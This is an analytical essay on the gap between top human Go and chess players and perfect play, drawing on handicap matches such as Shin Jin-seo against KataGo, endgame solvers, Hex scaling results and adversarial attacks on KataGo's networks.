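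Both figures assume komi of half a point, which may be wrong. In November 2018 the professional Li Qincheng beat Fine Art with two stones in an exhibition game after winning a Tencent tournament. A contributor to *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) noticed that Black still seemed to be giving 7.5 points of komi. By KataGo's estimates, Li would then have started about 11 points ahead instead of 18, which is closer to an advantage of just over one stone. If the January games had the same komi, the professionals' average loss falls to about 21 points at the smaller standard deviation, or 2.2 stones.

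The same announcement quotes Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in its matches. He had lost to Master in slow games with a four-stone handicap. Huang is an amateur, so his losses do not show that Master is four stones stronger than the champions.

### Lee Sedol and HanDol

In November 2019 Lee Sedol announced his retirement, saying that even the best human was not at the top because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He delayed his official retirement to play three games against HanDol, a program by the South Korean company NHN. HanDol had beaten five of the country's best players in January 2019, according to The Korea Times. The organisers adjusted the handicap after each game based on the result, according to the forum thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019).

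| Game | Handicap | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 December 2019) | Two stones | Lee |
| 2 (19 December) | None | HanDol |
| 3 (21 December) | Two stones | HanDol, after 181 moves |

Lee won the first game with an unusually defensive strategy, and commentators thought his 78th move was critical. They also said that HanDol made some unusual mistakes, according to The Korea Times (2019). Lee said he felt "a little bit empty" and that the program had homework to do. After losing the third game he was still not convinced that HanDol was strong at handicap Go, and thought that one of his younger colleagues could probably have won it. (This comes from a contributor to *Lee Sedol v HanDol* who was paraphrasing an interview.)

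One win each at two stones is consistent with an even match at that handicap, but also with many other explanations. HanDol probably made its mistakes in positions that rarely arise when a program plays itself, the kind of weakness that Wang, Gleave and colleagues later looked for in KataGo. Few programs of the time had trained much on games that start with a large deficit, and a program that plays badly from behind makes its human opponent look closer to it in strength than he is.

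Nobody has shown that this is what happened to HanDol, and Lee's own doubts came from a single lost game.

### The 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

The best evidence so far comes from a three-game match in July 2026, in which Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones against KataGo. The Korea Baduk Association organised it in Seoul for the tenth anniversary of Lee's match with AlphaGo. Shin chose the handicap. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would make him the favourite.

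The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop computing during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), so in a game of 290 moves it could compute for at most 48 minutes. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, linked by the Go server Tygem. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it could search about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. That is more than three times the largest search in Vargo's tests, but more hardware or time would have made the program stronger.

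Until the organisers invited him, Shin had never won at two stones or lost at three against the program of similar strength he practised with, according to Ryu (2026), in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다*. He put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight, and at 60–70% or more if it stayed quiet until the late stages. He therefore planned to avoid fighting and bring as much of the 18-point lead as possible to the endgame.

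**Game 1 (17 July).** KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin thought it might have lost a point, but it made his month of preparation useless, and he never got the kind of game he wanted. In a fight on the lower side, around move 103, he tried to split two groups of White stones, and the estimated winning chance swung to White for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right corner. Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind by the program's estimate, with almost two hours left on his clock.

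**Game 2 (19 July).** KataGo opened on the same point and soon invaded a corner, and Shin steered the game into a joseki, a standard sequence of corner moves that both sides can play from memory. The players made 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Shin could have ended the sequence sooner but chose a longer variation.

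The method works because memorised moves lose no points and use up space. About 26 of Shin's moves came from the joseki, which left less room for the fights he expected to lose. He still had to win one fight, and in it he cut White's large central group in two after checking that he had enough time to calculate. He later called the cut the winning move. Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착”* reports that the cut raised his lead from six points to eight but lowered his estimated winning chance from 99% to 98%, because it made the position more complicated. The chance later dropped to 89%, and Shin thought for a while that he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours.

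**Game 3 (21 July).** KataGo opened on a different corner point. Shin took 2 minutes 25 seconds to reply and deliberately left the pattern he had practised, even though it had given him a very high winning rate, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*. He took territory, built a large area from the top towards the centre, and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves without a major fight. Kyunghyang Shinmun put his winning chance at 99% throughout, while The Korea Times reported that it never fell below 95%.

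Shin said afterwards that he was still not confident he would beat KataGo consistently at two stones. He was cautious about changing the handicap for a rematch, although Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as wanting to try a less favourable start next time.

### How many points Shin gave up

Because Go has a score, the match gives more than two wins and a loss. Every mistake by Black reduces Black's lead and every mistake by White increases it, so

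lead at the start − final margin = Shin's point loss − KataGo's point loss.

This difference is Shin's net loss. Broadcasters put the starting lead at about 18.5 points, close to KataGo's 18.4 for two stones with komi at half a point. Results from human games roughly agree. In Vargo's thread, Bill Spight recalled that in 1976 he had used professional handicap games to calculate the value of a stone as about 13¾ points, with the first stone worth half as much, which would make two stones worth about 20.6 points.

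| Game | Final margin for Shin | Net loss from 18.5 | Net loss from 17 (Yangcheng Evening News' figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.8 when he resigned | 47.3 | 45.8 |
| 2 | +4.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | +11.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The first figure is the least reliable. Shin had certainly lost more than 18.5 points, since he was behind, but late in the game he started a ko fight (a battle over repeated captures) as a final attempt to recover. A player who is already losing will try moves that lose points if the opponent answers correctly, so the 47 points include some that he gave up on purpose.

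One very bad game raised the average net loss over the three games to about 23 points, more than the lead that two stones provide, yet Shin won the match. In the other two games, the loss was well below the lead. The handicap that makes a match even depends on how often the loss exceeds the lead, not on the average loss. The losses also vary so much that the average has a standard error of about 12 points.

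Two wins in three games are also consistent with a wide range of winning chances. A player who wins one game in five at this handicap would still win at least two out of three about one time in ten, and a player who wins nine in ten would lose at least one of the three about a quarter of the time. Three games are too few to show whether Shin is the favourite at two stones, so his own caution seems right.

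The match result is evidence against larger distances. If Shin's true average net loss were 32 points, the value of three stones, with a standard deviation of 15, he would win about 18% of games at two stones and at least two out of three about 9% of the time. If his average were 47 points, the value of four stones, he would win at least two out of three about 0.2% of the time. A distance of three stones is therefore still possible on the match results alone, though his unbeaten practice record at three stones makes it less likely. At a distance of four stones or more, he would have needed a great deal of luck to get the match result.

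### Why a safe leader distorts the figure

Shin was trying to win rather than to keep as many points as he could, and he earned a bonus of 50 million won for each win, whatever the margin. In Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, the commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional, says Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right corner in the third game to make the position simpler. That choice can be correct even though it loses points.

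Suppose Black leads by 15 points and can either close off a corner, which gives up 3 points, or fight for it. The fight loses nothing nine times in ten and 20 points the tenth time, an average loss of 2 points. Fighting therefore loses fewer points on average, but it loses the lead in one game out of ten. A player who cares only about winning closes off the corner, so part of Shin's net loss comes from playing safe rather than from a lack of skill.

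Safe play can also make the loss look too small. By closing off fights, Shin avoided the positions in which he expected to do worst, so the 7 points of the third game measure his play in positions that suited him. An opponent who understood this would keep the position open, even at some disadvantage. Shin said that KataGo, when behind, would not take risks that lowered its chance of winning, and he called this perfection a weakness. KataGo has a setting that makes it play more aggressively when it gives stones, but none of the match reports mentions whether Tygem used it.

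The size of the lead also changes the play. Shin said that in an even game he could not win by defending and would have to return to his usual fighting style to create complications. He would take more risks, and his net loss would probably be much larger than 7 or 14 points. With three stones he could give up more points for safety. The figures therefore apply to a two-stone game and can't simply be adjusted to predict the result at another handicap.

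Shin's net loss is only the difference between his mistakes and KataGo's, so his distance from optimal play is larger by however many points KataGo gave away. If KataGo gave away 5 points in the second game, Shin gave away 19. Shin thought one of KataGo's opening moves in game 1 lost a point.

### Three stones, or six

Many people expected Shin to do worse. The Korea Times reported that before the match, experts commonly said a single win would be a success, and some analysts suggested that even six stones might be necessary. They had reason for pessimism, because KataGo had won almost all its practice games against professionals at two stones, many could not hold it at three, and some had lost with four, according to Kim (2026) in *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*.

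These results don't contradict Shin's. They come from practice games, for which Kim gives no time limits, and a professional with five hours can calculate much more than one playing a quick game online. Most professionals are also weaker than Shin, and the distance to optimal play has to be measured from the best human. Six stones, worth about 73 points, is very hard to reconcile with a champion who lost 14 and 7 points in two successive games. The reports include no calculation for the six stones, and such a figure could easily come from adding up handicaps between programs, as in the sum that put Master six stones above a 9 dan.

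Shin's preparation, by contrast, may have made his results better than his general strength would suggest, because he spent months studying KataGo before the match, while KataGo had no preparation for him. The joseki in game 2 is an example, since he would have had to find more moves of his own against an opponent that avoided long standard sequences. Before he began to prepare, he had not won any practice games at two stones.

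Another reason for his results is psychological. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, its human opponent almost always assumes it has already worked out the answer. Professionals therefore avoid fights they might have won against another person. A perfect player with the same reputation would benefit in the same way.

### Players who learn from programs

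The distance between the best humans and optimal play can shrink, because humans improve. In 2017, DeepMind claimed in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* that artificial intelligence had made human players stronger and more creative. Professionals now train with KataGo, and television commentators use it to judge games. Shin said before the match that human play had clearly improved in the opening, while fights in the middle game still depend on human judgement and creativity.

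His match fits that description. The sequence of more than 50 moves in game 2 belongs to a family of joseki that programs introduced, and a professional in 2015 would not have known it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Shin played it without error. When he lost a game, it was in a fight after an unfamiliar opening move. After the third game, he said that humans make almost no mistakes once the shape of the board is settled.

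Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without ten years of learning from programs. If he is right, and two stones now make a roughly even match, the best humans have closed the gap to KataGo's level by at least a stone, or about 14 points a game, since 2016. This is one commentator's judgement on the day of a famous win, and DeepMind had an obvious interest in its own claim. The testimony is more convincing for the opening, where professionals now visibly play moves they once rejected, than for the game as a whole.

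Memorised openings help less against a perfect player than against KataGo. In game 2, KataGo played the main line of a joseki, which let Shin keep to moves he knew. A perfect player trying to win could leave the line wherever doing so lost little. Shin's loss in game 1 began when KataGo made a move of that kind, which by his estimate gave up about one point but took him out of his preparation.

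## How close the best programs are to perfect play

The handicap at which a champion breaks even against KataGo doesn't include KataGo's own distance from perfect play. In most positions nobody can measure that distance, because nobody knows the best move. The exceptions are chess endings with few pieces, a handful of smaller games and some specially constructed Go endgames. A program can win almost every game without playing perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which finds an optimal move in every legal position according to an exact solver.

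### Chess endings

Anderson and colleagues checked human moves against a tablebase covering up to six pieces. From about a million tournament games between strong players, they took 880,000 positions in which the player to move was not already lost. They counted a blunder whenever the move worsened the game-theoretic value. The blunder rate depended mainly on how many of the legal moves were blunders. If that share is β, a simple formula fits the data well:

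blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β),

where c is how many times likelier the player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was c ≈ 100 for the tournament players and c ≈ 15 for amateurs who had three minutes for a whole online game.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Blunder rate, online amateurs | Blunder rate, tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
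| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

These figures come from the fitted formula, not raw counts. They still show that when only one in ten available moves preserves the result, strong players lose at least half a point about one time in 12, even with six pieces or fewer on the board. The blunder rate falls as ratings rise, but more slowly among the strongest players. Players rated 2700 blunder more often in the most dangerous positions than online players rated 1200 do in fairly safe ones.

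Engines do far better. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, on every position in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, leaving out those where no move could change the result. The rates below combine its mistakes across the six four-piece types, which together contain 20.6 million positions.

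| Network (self-play rating) | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1717) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 120 |
| Strong (3062) | 1 in 430 | 1 in 29,000 |

With three pieces on the board, the strong network made no mistakes when it used search. The remaining errors came mostly from endings with a king and pawn on each side. In one winning position, the engine favored a king move that only draws until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

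Stockfish's network also makes mistakes without search. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested it and Leela's network on endings with up to five pieces. Stockfish's network chose a move that worsened the result in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. Both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers added a search of 400 positions per move.

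A tournament engine searches many thousands of times more than that, so its play with four or five pieces must be very close to perfect. But search helps most in small endings, where it can often reach the end of the game, which it cannot do with 30 pieces on the board. *Diversifying AI* (2023) calls it uncertain whether chess engines are near optimal play, since the top engines were still getting stronger with each season of the Top Chess Engine Championship. The draws in correspondence chess and the shrinking gains from extra thinking time suggest that little is left to gain, but both would also occur if engines shared the same blind spots.

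### Two solved games

A program can seem nearly perfect and still make many mistakes, as happened in awari, an African game in which players sow seeds around a board. Two of the best awari programs, Marvin and Softwari, competed at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Neither had met an opponent good enough to expose all its mistakes, and people assumed that both played almost perfectly. John Romein and Henri Bal then solved the game. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that, judged against their solution, Marvin had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time and Softwari 87%.

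The best example of a human who came close to perfect play is Marion Tinsley, an American who dominated checkers from the 1950s to the early 1990s. By the usual count, he lost only seven games in a career of about 45 years. Two of those losses were to Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook in a 1992 title match, which Tinsley won with four wins and 33 draws. In 2007, Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play.

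A player who lost two games in 39 and drew the rest would be rated only 18 points below his opponent. A perfect player might have done better against Tinsley than Chinook did, since Chinook lost four games to him. Still, Tinsley's record leaves room for only a small gap unless a perfect player could create problems that neither Chinook nor any human opponent ever set him. Chess has no comparable human player, since today's champions lose to engines nearly every time.

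### How strength levels off in Hex

In Hex, researchers can track programs' progress all the way to perfect play. Two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play to a rating of zero and measure how far each network was from it.

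The best rating available for a given amount of training follows a simple pattern. It stays near the level of random play at first, then rises in a straight line, then stops at zero. On the rising part, Jones's fit is

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the length of the board's side. The table applies the formula and stops it at zero.

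| Operations in training | 5×5 board | 7×7 board | 9×9 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0 (perfect) | −780 | −1640 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0 | −270 | −1130 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 | −620 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0 | 0 | −110 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds about 500 rating points until the network reaches the ceiling. Each extra row and column increases the computing needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Reaching almost perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card.

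A researcher limited to 10¹⁵ operations on the 9×9 board would see a steady rise of 510 points per step and could not tell from those results whether the ceiling was 620 points away or 6,000. Jones knew where it was only because of MoHex. This is a serious problem for anyone who extends a chess or Go trend from below the ceiling.

But Jones could predict results on larger boards from results on smaller ones, because the pattern shifted regularly with board size. The same idea might work for Go, which people also play on smaller boards, if somebody knew the results of perfect play on enough of them. Chess has no standard series of smaller boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows with computing in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, so the rising part is not unique to Hex.

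The rise also fits a toy model that Jones describes. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computing power then wins two thirds of the games, close to what he observed. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of 400 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The gain would continue forever in the toy game because there is no highest possible number, but real games have a best possible move, so the model fails at perfect play.

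Hex and Go with a half-point komi cannot end in draws, so small improvements in play keep showing up in the results, whereas in chess draws hide them.

### What is known about Go

On the 7×7 Go board, programs seem to play perfectly or very nearly so. Morandin and colleagues report that more than ten of their earlier training runs on that board succeeded. The best networks opened with the moves that strong professionals had worked out as probably optimal, and estimated Black's advantage at 9 points, which would be the fair komi. The experiments don't prove that value, and the evidence is a little weaker than their summary suggests. They write that a half-point change in komi would let the networks win with 95% confidence, citing a steepness β above 2. By their own formula, β = 2 gives only 73%, and 95% needs a β of about 6.

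No solver could check the moves of the same group's program in 9×9 Go, so how far it is from perfect play is unknown, just as it is on the full board.

Solvers can find exact answers for some endgames on the full board. When safe stones divide the remaining territory into separate areas, a solver can evaluate each area and combine the results. Husna and Müller used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 hard problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, along with easier positions derived from similar problems. In the 22 problems, White can win by exactly half a point, so White loses the game by giving up a single point. The table gives the share of correct moves for two KataGo networks.

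| Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits a move | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| 126 positions from perfectly played games | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 371 simpler positions | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The strong network's accuracy first rose and then fell as the search limit increased from 100 visits to 102,400. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo estimated its winning chance at below 40% and chose a losing move, even after more than 200,000 visits. When the strong network played the 126 positions against the solver with 500 visits a move, it kept the win in 90.8% of the games.

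These are real mistakes by a program far stronger than any human, but they are mostly small. The difficult problems contain several areas of almost equal value, and KataGo often takes a simple capture that is worth slightly less than the best move. Such a mistake may lose only a point, which matters when the margin is half a point but hardly affects the number of handicap stones a champion needs. The problems also don't test the opening and the middle game, where most of the points are at stake.

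### How much KataGo gains from search

Informal tests give a rough idea of how much KataGo's rating rises when it searches more. In Vargo's 2020 experiments, KataGo with 16 playouts per move scored 32% against a fixed opponent, and with 50 playouts it scored 75%. That is a gain of about 320 rating points from three times as much search, or roughly 200 points per doubling, which is large because 16 playouts are so few. Vargo does not give the number of games.

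Vargo's handicap games allow an estimate, in points, of the value of extra search. With 8,000 visits a move, KataGo lost 6 games out of 10 when it gave three stones to a cautious version of itself limited to 35 playouts. So 230 times as much search, nearly eight doublings, was worth slightly less than three stones. That is about 30 points in total, or about 4 points per doubling on average, with the earlier doublings presumably gaining more than the later ones.

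A second estimate is based on KataGo's strength relative to the best human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move. In the 2026 match, KataGo could search about 26,000 variations per move and was roughly even with Shin Jin-seo when giving him a two-stone handicap. If 64 visits made it his equal without a handicap, then almost nine doublings of search gained about 18 points, or 2 points each. The calculation is loose because Shin had five hours per game and the two KataGo networks may have differed in strength. Both estimates are averages over the whole range and do not show how much the next doubling would add.

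If the next doubling of search gained 1 point and each later doubling gained 80% as much as the one before, unlimited search would add 5 points in total, or 20 points if the rate were 95%. Nobody has measured the decline precisely enough to choose between these rates. A network that misjudges some positions may also keep misjudging them however long it searches, as happened in the endgame problem.

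### Why many rating points can be worth less than a stone

The two networks in Husna and Müller's tests have self-play ratings of 7,098 and 13,489. Taken literally, the gap of about 6,390 points means that the weaker network would win about one game in 10¹⁶. Yet on the 22 hardest problems, it chose the correct move without search 40% of the time, against 58% for the stronger one. The ratings come from long chains of games between neighbouring versions, and adding up the differences along a chain can overstate the gap in a direct match. This is only part of the reason rating gaps in Go grow so large near the top.

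The formula that Morandin and colleagues use for the chance of winning shows how points become rating points. If a player's expected lead is d points and the steepness is β, the odds of winning are e^(βd) to 1. By the Elo formula this corresponds to a rating advantage of

400 × βd / ln 10, or about 174 × β × d.

The steepness depends on how much the result varies from game to game. A 5-point lead means little when both players make large, unpredictable mistakes, but is practically decisive when neither ever loses more than a point or two.

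KataGo estimates that two handicap stones with normal komi give a lead of 12.4 points and a 95.3% chance of winning. That implies a β of about 0.24, so each point of lead is worth about 42 rating points. The amateur figures in the table come from the European results mentioned earlier and follow the custom that one rank is worth one stone.

| Players | Rating points per stone |
|---|---|
| Amateurs from 20 to 6 kyu | about 50 |
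| Amateurs from 4 to 6 dan | about 190 |
| KataGo against itself (β = 0.24) | about 550 |
| Imaginary players closer to perfection (β = 1) | about 2,260 |

In the forum thread *Human level far below the optimum*, one contributor suggests that a player could be more than 1,000 rating points below perfect play and still be too strong for a one-stone handicap against a perfect player. If a stone is worth 13 points, this requires a β above 0.44, which is less than twice KataGo's value. Such a β is plausible for players who make fewer mistakes than KataGo, because their results would vary less.

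A new network that beats the old one by 300 rating points may have gained about 7 points on the board per game, or only half that if β has doubled. Self-play ratings could rise by thousands of points while the remaining distance to perfect play stays below one stone. A large rating gain therefore does not prove that there were many points on the board left to gain.

### Errors that an opponent can force

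The strongest evidence that Go programs are far from perfect comes from opponents trained to beat them. During the attack by Wang and colleagues, which captures a ring-shaped group, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

An earlier, simpler version of the attack got KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass while the network was behind under the computer rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of the games after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. With a rule against early passing in place, it lost all 1,000 games. The researchers found the ring attack only when they trained against this protected version.

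People can use the ring attack too. An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a Go server. He even won after giving KataGo nine stones, which are worth over 100 points. These wins don't show that he is nine stones stronger than the program, or how he would do in an ordinary game, because he was playing something close to a best response to KataGo.

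KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The new networks defended well against the original attacker, but further training made the attacker effective again. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence on later networks and tried two defences of their own. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the problem. In each row of the table, the attacker had adapted to the network it faced.

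| Go program | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
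| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences increased the computation needed for attacks, and each worked against the attackers it had trained on, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Almost all the successful attacks were again variations on the ring. One exception beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from recapturing.

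The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how the networks of 2025 and 2026 would do against a new attacker. Those networks include the one that Shin beat twice with ordinary play. Wang and colleagues thought that enough training of this kind might eventually make attacks require too much computation, but the 2024 results show no sign that KataGo had reached that point.

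Losing a ring of stones costs KataGo a huge number of points, but it hardly affects the program's average point loss because the positions are rare in ordinary games. Amateurs and professionals used KataGo constantly after its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their work in 2022. If KataGo lost 100 points this way in one ordinary game in 1,000, that would add a tenth of a point per game to its average loss. To add 13 points, about one handicap stone, KataGo would have to lose a ring in 13% of games, and every regular user would have noticed.

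A score-maximising perfect player would not give up dozens of points to set up a ring of stones that a correct reply would refute. It would exploit KataGo's mistakes if a ring formed on its own, but that seldom happens. The attacks are evidence that KataGo loses by a very large margin to an opponent that best exploits its weaknesses.

The attacks on KataGo show that years of self-play can leave a serious misjudgement undetected, and the same could be true of smaller ones. If every network of this type overvalued a common opening by 3 points, the error would affect a large share of ordinary games. Self-play would not reveal it, and an attacker would have little reason to look for it because 3 points are rarely enough to win. Such errors would add more to the distance between KataGo and optimal play than its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups does, and no solver can yet check for them on a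 full board.

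## How the distance limits the handicap that can be overcome

A champion's mistakes set a limit on the handicap that anyone can give the champion and still win. The argument has four steps:

1. A handicap has a fixed size. If both sides play perfectly from then on, the weaker side keeps the whole advantage.
2. The stronger side can recover the advantage only through the weaker side's errors.
3. A player's errors in a game add up to a limited total.
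4. Beyond some handicap, therefore, no opponent, however strong, wins more than half the games against that player.

The first two steps follow from the definition of game-theoretic value. A player's best move preserves the value and a worse one lowers it, so a player who is behind can recover only if the opponent makes a mistake.

The third step is a claim about people. It is certainly true in extreme cases. A lone king can never give checkmate, so a perfect chess player with no other pieces could not score more than half against anyone. Against a champion, the limit is a much smaller handicap. It depends on how much the champion loses through mistakes and on whether some opponents can make the champion lose more.

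Two handicaps of equal value can also be unequally hard to keep. In the Go server discussion *How much stronger can AI be?*, one contributor proposes measuring the gap between professionals and KataGo with a large reverse komi (points given to Black). Another replies that handicap stones also test how well Black attacks, because a stone on the side of the board does little unless Black uses it to attack. Two stones and 18 points of reverse komi may have the same game-theoretic value, but a player who attacks badly would lose more of that value if given the stones.

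### The break-even handicap in Go

Let h be the handicap in points, L the human's total point loss in the game and M the machine's. By the same accounting as in Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo, the machine's final margin is L − M − h, so it wins when

L − M > h.

For a machine that never errs, M is 0, and it wins whenever L exceeds h. Its break-even handicap is therefore the human's median loss, which the human exceeds in half the games. The median can be far from the mean. Shin's net losses, for example, average 23 points but have a median of 14.

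This example assumes that a champion loses an average of 25 points a game, with a standard deviation of 12, and that a strong program loses an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two losses are independent, the champion's net loss to the program averages 17 points, with a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13. The leads are KataGo's estimates with komi at half a point, and one stone means Black moves first.

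| Handicap | Black's lead | Perfect opponent wins | Program wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 4.8 | 95% | 83% |
| 2 stones | 18.4 | 71% | 46% |
| 3 stones | 32.1 | 28% | 12% |
| 4 stones | 47.3 | 3% | 1% |

The program breaks even with the champion at a handicap of 17 points, just under two stones. A perfect opponent would break even at 25 points, about two and a half stones. Each point that the program stops losing raises its break-even handicap by one point. After eight points of improvement it plays perfectly, and the break-even handicap then depends only on the champion's play.

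Variation in the champion's loss from game to game matters most at large handicaps. If the average loss stays the same but the standard deviation is 20 points instead of 12, the perfect opponent wins 13% of games at four stones instead of 3%. A player who is behind by more than the opponent usually gives away therefore benefits from a volatile game.

### In chess, an error has to change the result

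The game-theoretic value of a chess position is only a win, a draw or a loss, so it mostly doesn't reflect the size of a handicap. A player who starts without a knight would almost certainly lose every game against perfect play, and so would one who starts without a queen.

A chess handicap smaller than the draw margin still leaves the game drawn with perfect play. A perfect player who gives such a handicap never loses, and so scores at least half against anybody. The break-even handicap is therefore at least as large as the draw margin, even against an almost perfect human.

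When the handicap exceeds the margin, the stronger side needs the opponent to make a move that changes the result, which Anderson and colleagues count as a blunder. One blunder turns the lost game into a draw and a second wins it, though a single serious enough error can do both. Smaller mistakes that keep the forced win don't change the result by themselves, but they bring the game closer to the point where the win disappears, and there a larger share of the legal moves are blunders.

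Anderson's formula for strong tournament players can show how much this matters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that titled players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat a program that gave its queen for a knight. The last column is the chance of making 70 moves in a row without throwing away the win.

| Share of legal moves that lose the win | Blunder rate per move | Chance of 70 moves without a blunder |
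|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 74% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.2% |

The formula comes from endings with at most six pieces, and the share would change from move to move in a real game, so the table is only an illustration. It shows why a bigger handicap helps even though the game-theoretic value stays the same. Far fewer moves throw away the win with an extra queen than with an extra pawn. The stronger side can't reduce the handicap, but it can look for positions where most natural moves are mistakes, and it can prolong the game. At a 50% share, a 40-move game would raise the human's chance from 50% to 67%.

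Level positions can also be harder for one side than the other. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in the results of chess positions that engines assess as equal.

### The errors depend on the opponent

A player's total errors depend on the opponent, but the third step of the argument treats them as the same against everyone. Suppose that a trick move in Go loses White 2 points if Black answers correctly and gains White 10 points if Black goes wrong. The move gains points on average if Black goes wrong more than one time in six. A score-maximising perfect player would never play it. A player who knows Black's habits would play it, which would make M slightly larger and L much larger.

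The true limit is therefore the largest handicap at which the opponent who scores the most against that particular human still wins half the games. This limit can be far higher than the one for error-free play. For example, the ring attack beat KataGo even after giving it nine stones.

Leela Chess Zero is weaker than Stockfish from ordinary starting positions, but its developers have also trained versions of it to play against people while starting without a piece. Leela lost to Stockfish in the final of every Top Chess Engine Championship from season 23 to season 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to a list in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, calls them "way better than any normal engine in odds play" in the thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).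 He bases this on tests against programs trained on human games, and expects the advantage to be smaller against traditional engines.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers adjusted Leela's network on games in which an earlier version played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. From these games, the network could learn which positions strong humans tend to mishandle even when Leela is objectively lost. In an unofficial online match, it gave grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman a knight and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, a score of 83%. The best previous result against grandmasters at that handicap and time limit was much lower, 33% by the engine Komodo Dragon over three matches, though the opponents were different.

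The search had to change as well as the network. In a lost position, an ordinary search finds the refutation of every trap, so it rates traps no higher than quiet moves. In the thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman asks why one move should be better than another if both lead to checkmate against perfect play.

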